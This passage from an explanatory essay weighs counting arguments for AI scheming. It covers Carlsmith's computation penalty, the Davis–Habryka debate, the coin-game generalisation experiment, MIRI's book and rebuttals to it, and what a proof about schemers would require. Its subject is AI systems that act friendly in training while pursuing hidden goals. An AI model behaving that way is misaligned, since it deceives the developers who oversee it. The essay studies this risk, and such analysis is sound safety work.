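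The penalty for extra computation is just as uncertain. In a toy calculation, Carlsmith supposes that deciding to scheme uses ten of the 10,000 steps available to a network, or 0.1%. He thinks this would probably matter more than the benefit of a simpler goal. However, under a prior that divides a program's weight by its running time, taking 0.1% longer reduces the weight by only about 0.1%. Byrnes accepted that a preference for fast programs gives some evidence against scheming, but thought the evidence might be infinitesimal. The penalty could be larger for a network with a fixed number of layers, if scheming used steps that the network needed for the task.

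### What does counting add?

In a review of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Zack Davis, who writes about AI and rationality, asked what counting contributes once we weight hypotheses by simplicity. Most lottery tickets lose, so a particular ticket will probably lose, but this inference works only because every ticket has the same chance. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses. Almost all possible values for its bias are wrong, yet we can be confident that the true value is close to 0.6. If we treat all values as equally likely before the tosses, there is about a 95% chance after them that the true value is between 0.57 and 0.63.

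Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, replied that we can still count if we weight each possibility by its probability. For a finite list, this is how we calculate the probability of a group of possibilities. Davis thought it was confusing to call every correct probability calculation a counting argument. Whatever we call the method, the weights can reverse the result of a bare count, as they did for the line and the memorisers.

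Davis also cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained a system on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the system learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training episodes fixed the problem. A vast number of strange rules would also have matched those episodes, so counting rules alone gives no reason to expect such a small change to work.

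Habryka argued that under any reasonable description of a network's prior, the unwanted ways of generalising vastly outweigh the wanted ones. Davis asked why this wouldn't also rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages missing from their instruction training. Byrnes suggested that capability could explain the difference. The system in the video game was nowhere near capable of scheming, so its success doesn't show what training would do to a system that would have a reason to behave well under almost any goal. He accepted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence if scheming is out of reach for other reasons.

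### The argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make a related argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that a mature AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", however developers train it. In supporting material online, they argue that many possible goals could lead a system to act friendly in training, and that most of these goals would have terrible results if a powerful system pursued them hard. The system's friendly answers are weak evidence of which goal it has, because its developers trained it until it gave such answers.

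They also compare training to evolution. Natural selection rewarded our ancestors for reproducing, but it would have been hard to predict that their descendants would love ice cream. The comparison is meant to show that optimising for one thing can produce a desire for another, so the case doesn't depend only on the number of possible goals.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, apply the reasoning about possible goals to a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. Many motives could explain sharing food, and perhaps most of them aren't generous, but we don't conclude that the cookies are probably poisoned. This is a good objection to deriving a probability from a list of motives. The example is less reassuring about AI, because we trust coworkers partly from long experience with other people. If a friendly system and a schemer are equally likely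 to behave in a friendly way, observing that behaviour doesn't help us tell them apart.

Barnett and colleagues also reject the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can influence a brain only through the genome, which contains none of what an animal learns, whereas gradient descent adjusts every weight in a network directly. They think human learning is a closer comparison, since children taught that charging interest is immoral usually come to believe it. This is a reason to expect training to have predictable effects, but developers still have to choose training data that teach the right thing.

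In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges compares the book's argument to the creationist claim that proteins are too improbable to have evolved. The proteins that detect red and green light are about 96% similar, so evolution could make one by modifying the other instead of assembling it from nothing. AI developers also start from existing systems and train new ones on data that mostly come from people. The number of minds that could exist in principle is therefore irrelevant to what developers are likely to build. Gyges accepts that careless developers could still build something disastrous. To estimate that risk, we would have to study the systems that training can produce.

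In another discussion after the book appeared, Davis objected to MIRI's picture of training as unpredictable. He cited experiments in which researchers found continuous paths of low error between networks from different training runs, and others in which separately trained networks learned internal representations so similar that one network could use another's. He concluded that the results of training are more regular than people might have guessed in 2006. But he didn't conclude that powerful AI would be safe, because the simplest function that fits the data may not be the one we want. A MIRI employee replied that developers don't know which data would specify the right behaviour, and may not notice all the patterns in the data they use. This worry about how systems generalise would remain even if every training run gave the same result.

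### Does the conclusion hold under every reasonable measure?

If every reasonable measure gave the same answer, we wouldn't have to choose one. Habryka defended his conclusion this way, and so did a participant in a forum discussion in May 2026, who argued that friendly goals take up a tiny share of almost any space of possible minds. Someone replied that this was "just a counting argument about counting arguments". Saying "almost any space" requires a measure on the possible spaces, just as saying "most goals" requires a measure on goals.

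The participant then gave the example of all possible settings of an enormous language model's weights, with a fixed number of digits for each weight. Some settings would give a superintelligent system, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those systems would be friendly. To make friendly systems likely, we would have to add a lot of specific information to the distribution over settings.

This is at least a definite measure, though nobody has calculated the fraction. The reply compared it to the set of all DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse. Perhaps very few of these animals would have legs, yet evolution often produces legs. Training data also add much specific information. The participant agreed that the main task is to find out how training changes the initial distribution.

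The conclusion can't hold under every measure, because for any possible system we can choose a measure that gives it nearly all the probability. A proof would therefore first have to specify which measures are reasonable, on grounds that don't depend on whether they favour schemers. It would also need a definition of scheming that applies to the weight settings or programs being measured. Showing that most systems have goals unlike ours wouldn't be enough, because a system whose only goal is reward in the current episode is misaligned but isn't a schemer.

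The next step would be to find the smallest advantage that schemers have under any of these measures, after excluding systems that do badly in training. For programs, we can see how large an advantage would have to be to survive a change of language. Suppose schemers outweigh other systems by a factor of 2^*R* in one language, and each language needs *t* bits of instructions to simulate the other. Changing the language can reduce the schemers' weight by a factor of up to 2^*t* and increase the others' weight by the same factor, so the ratio is still at least

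2^(*R* − 2*t*).

If *t* is 1,000, *R* must be more than 2,000 for us to be sure that schemers keep their advantage. In the earlier example, where scheming took 20 bits and the intended goal took 50, *R* was only 30. That advantage might survive a change between two ordinary languages, but the general theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Finally, the proof would have to connect the measures to training. Suppose the probabilities that training produces schemers and non-schemers can each differ by a factor of up to 1,000 from their probabilities under some reasonable measure. Schemers would then have to be more than a million times as probable as non-schemers under that measure before we could be sure that training favours them. We could test the method on cases where we know the outcome, such as the addition network and the video game with the coin. If it wrongly predicted failure in those cases,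 we would have little reason to trust its predictions about schemers.
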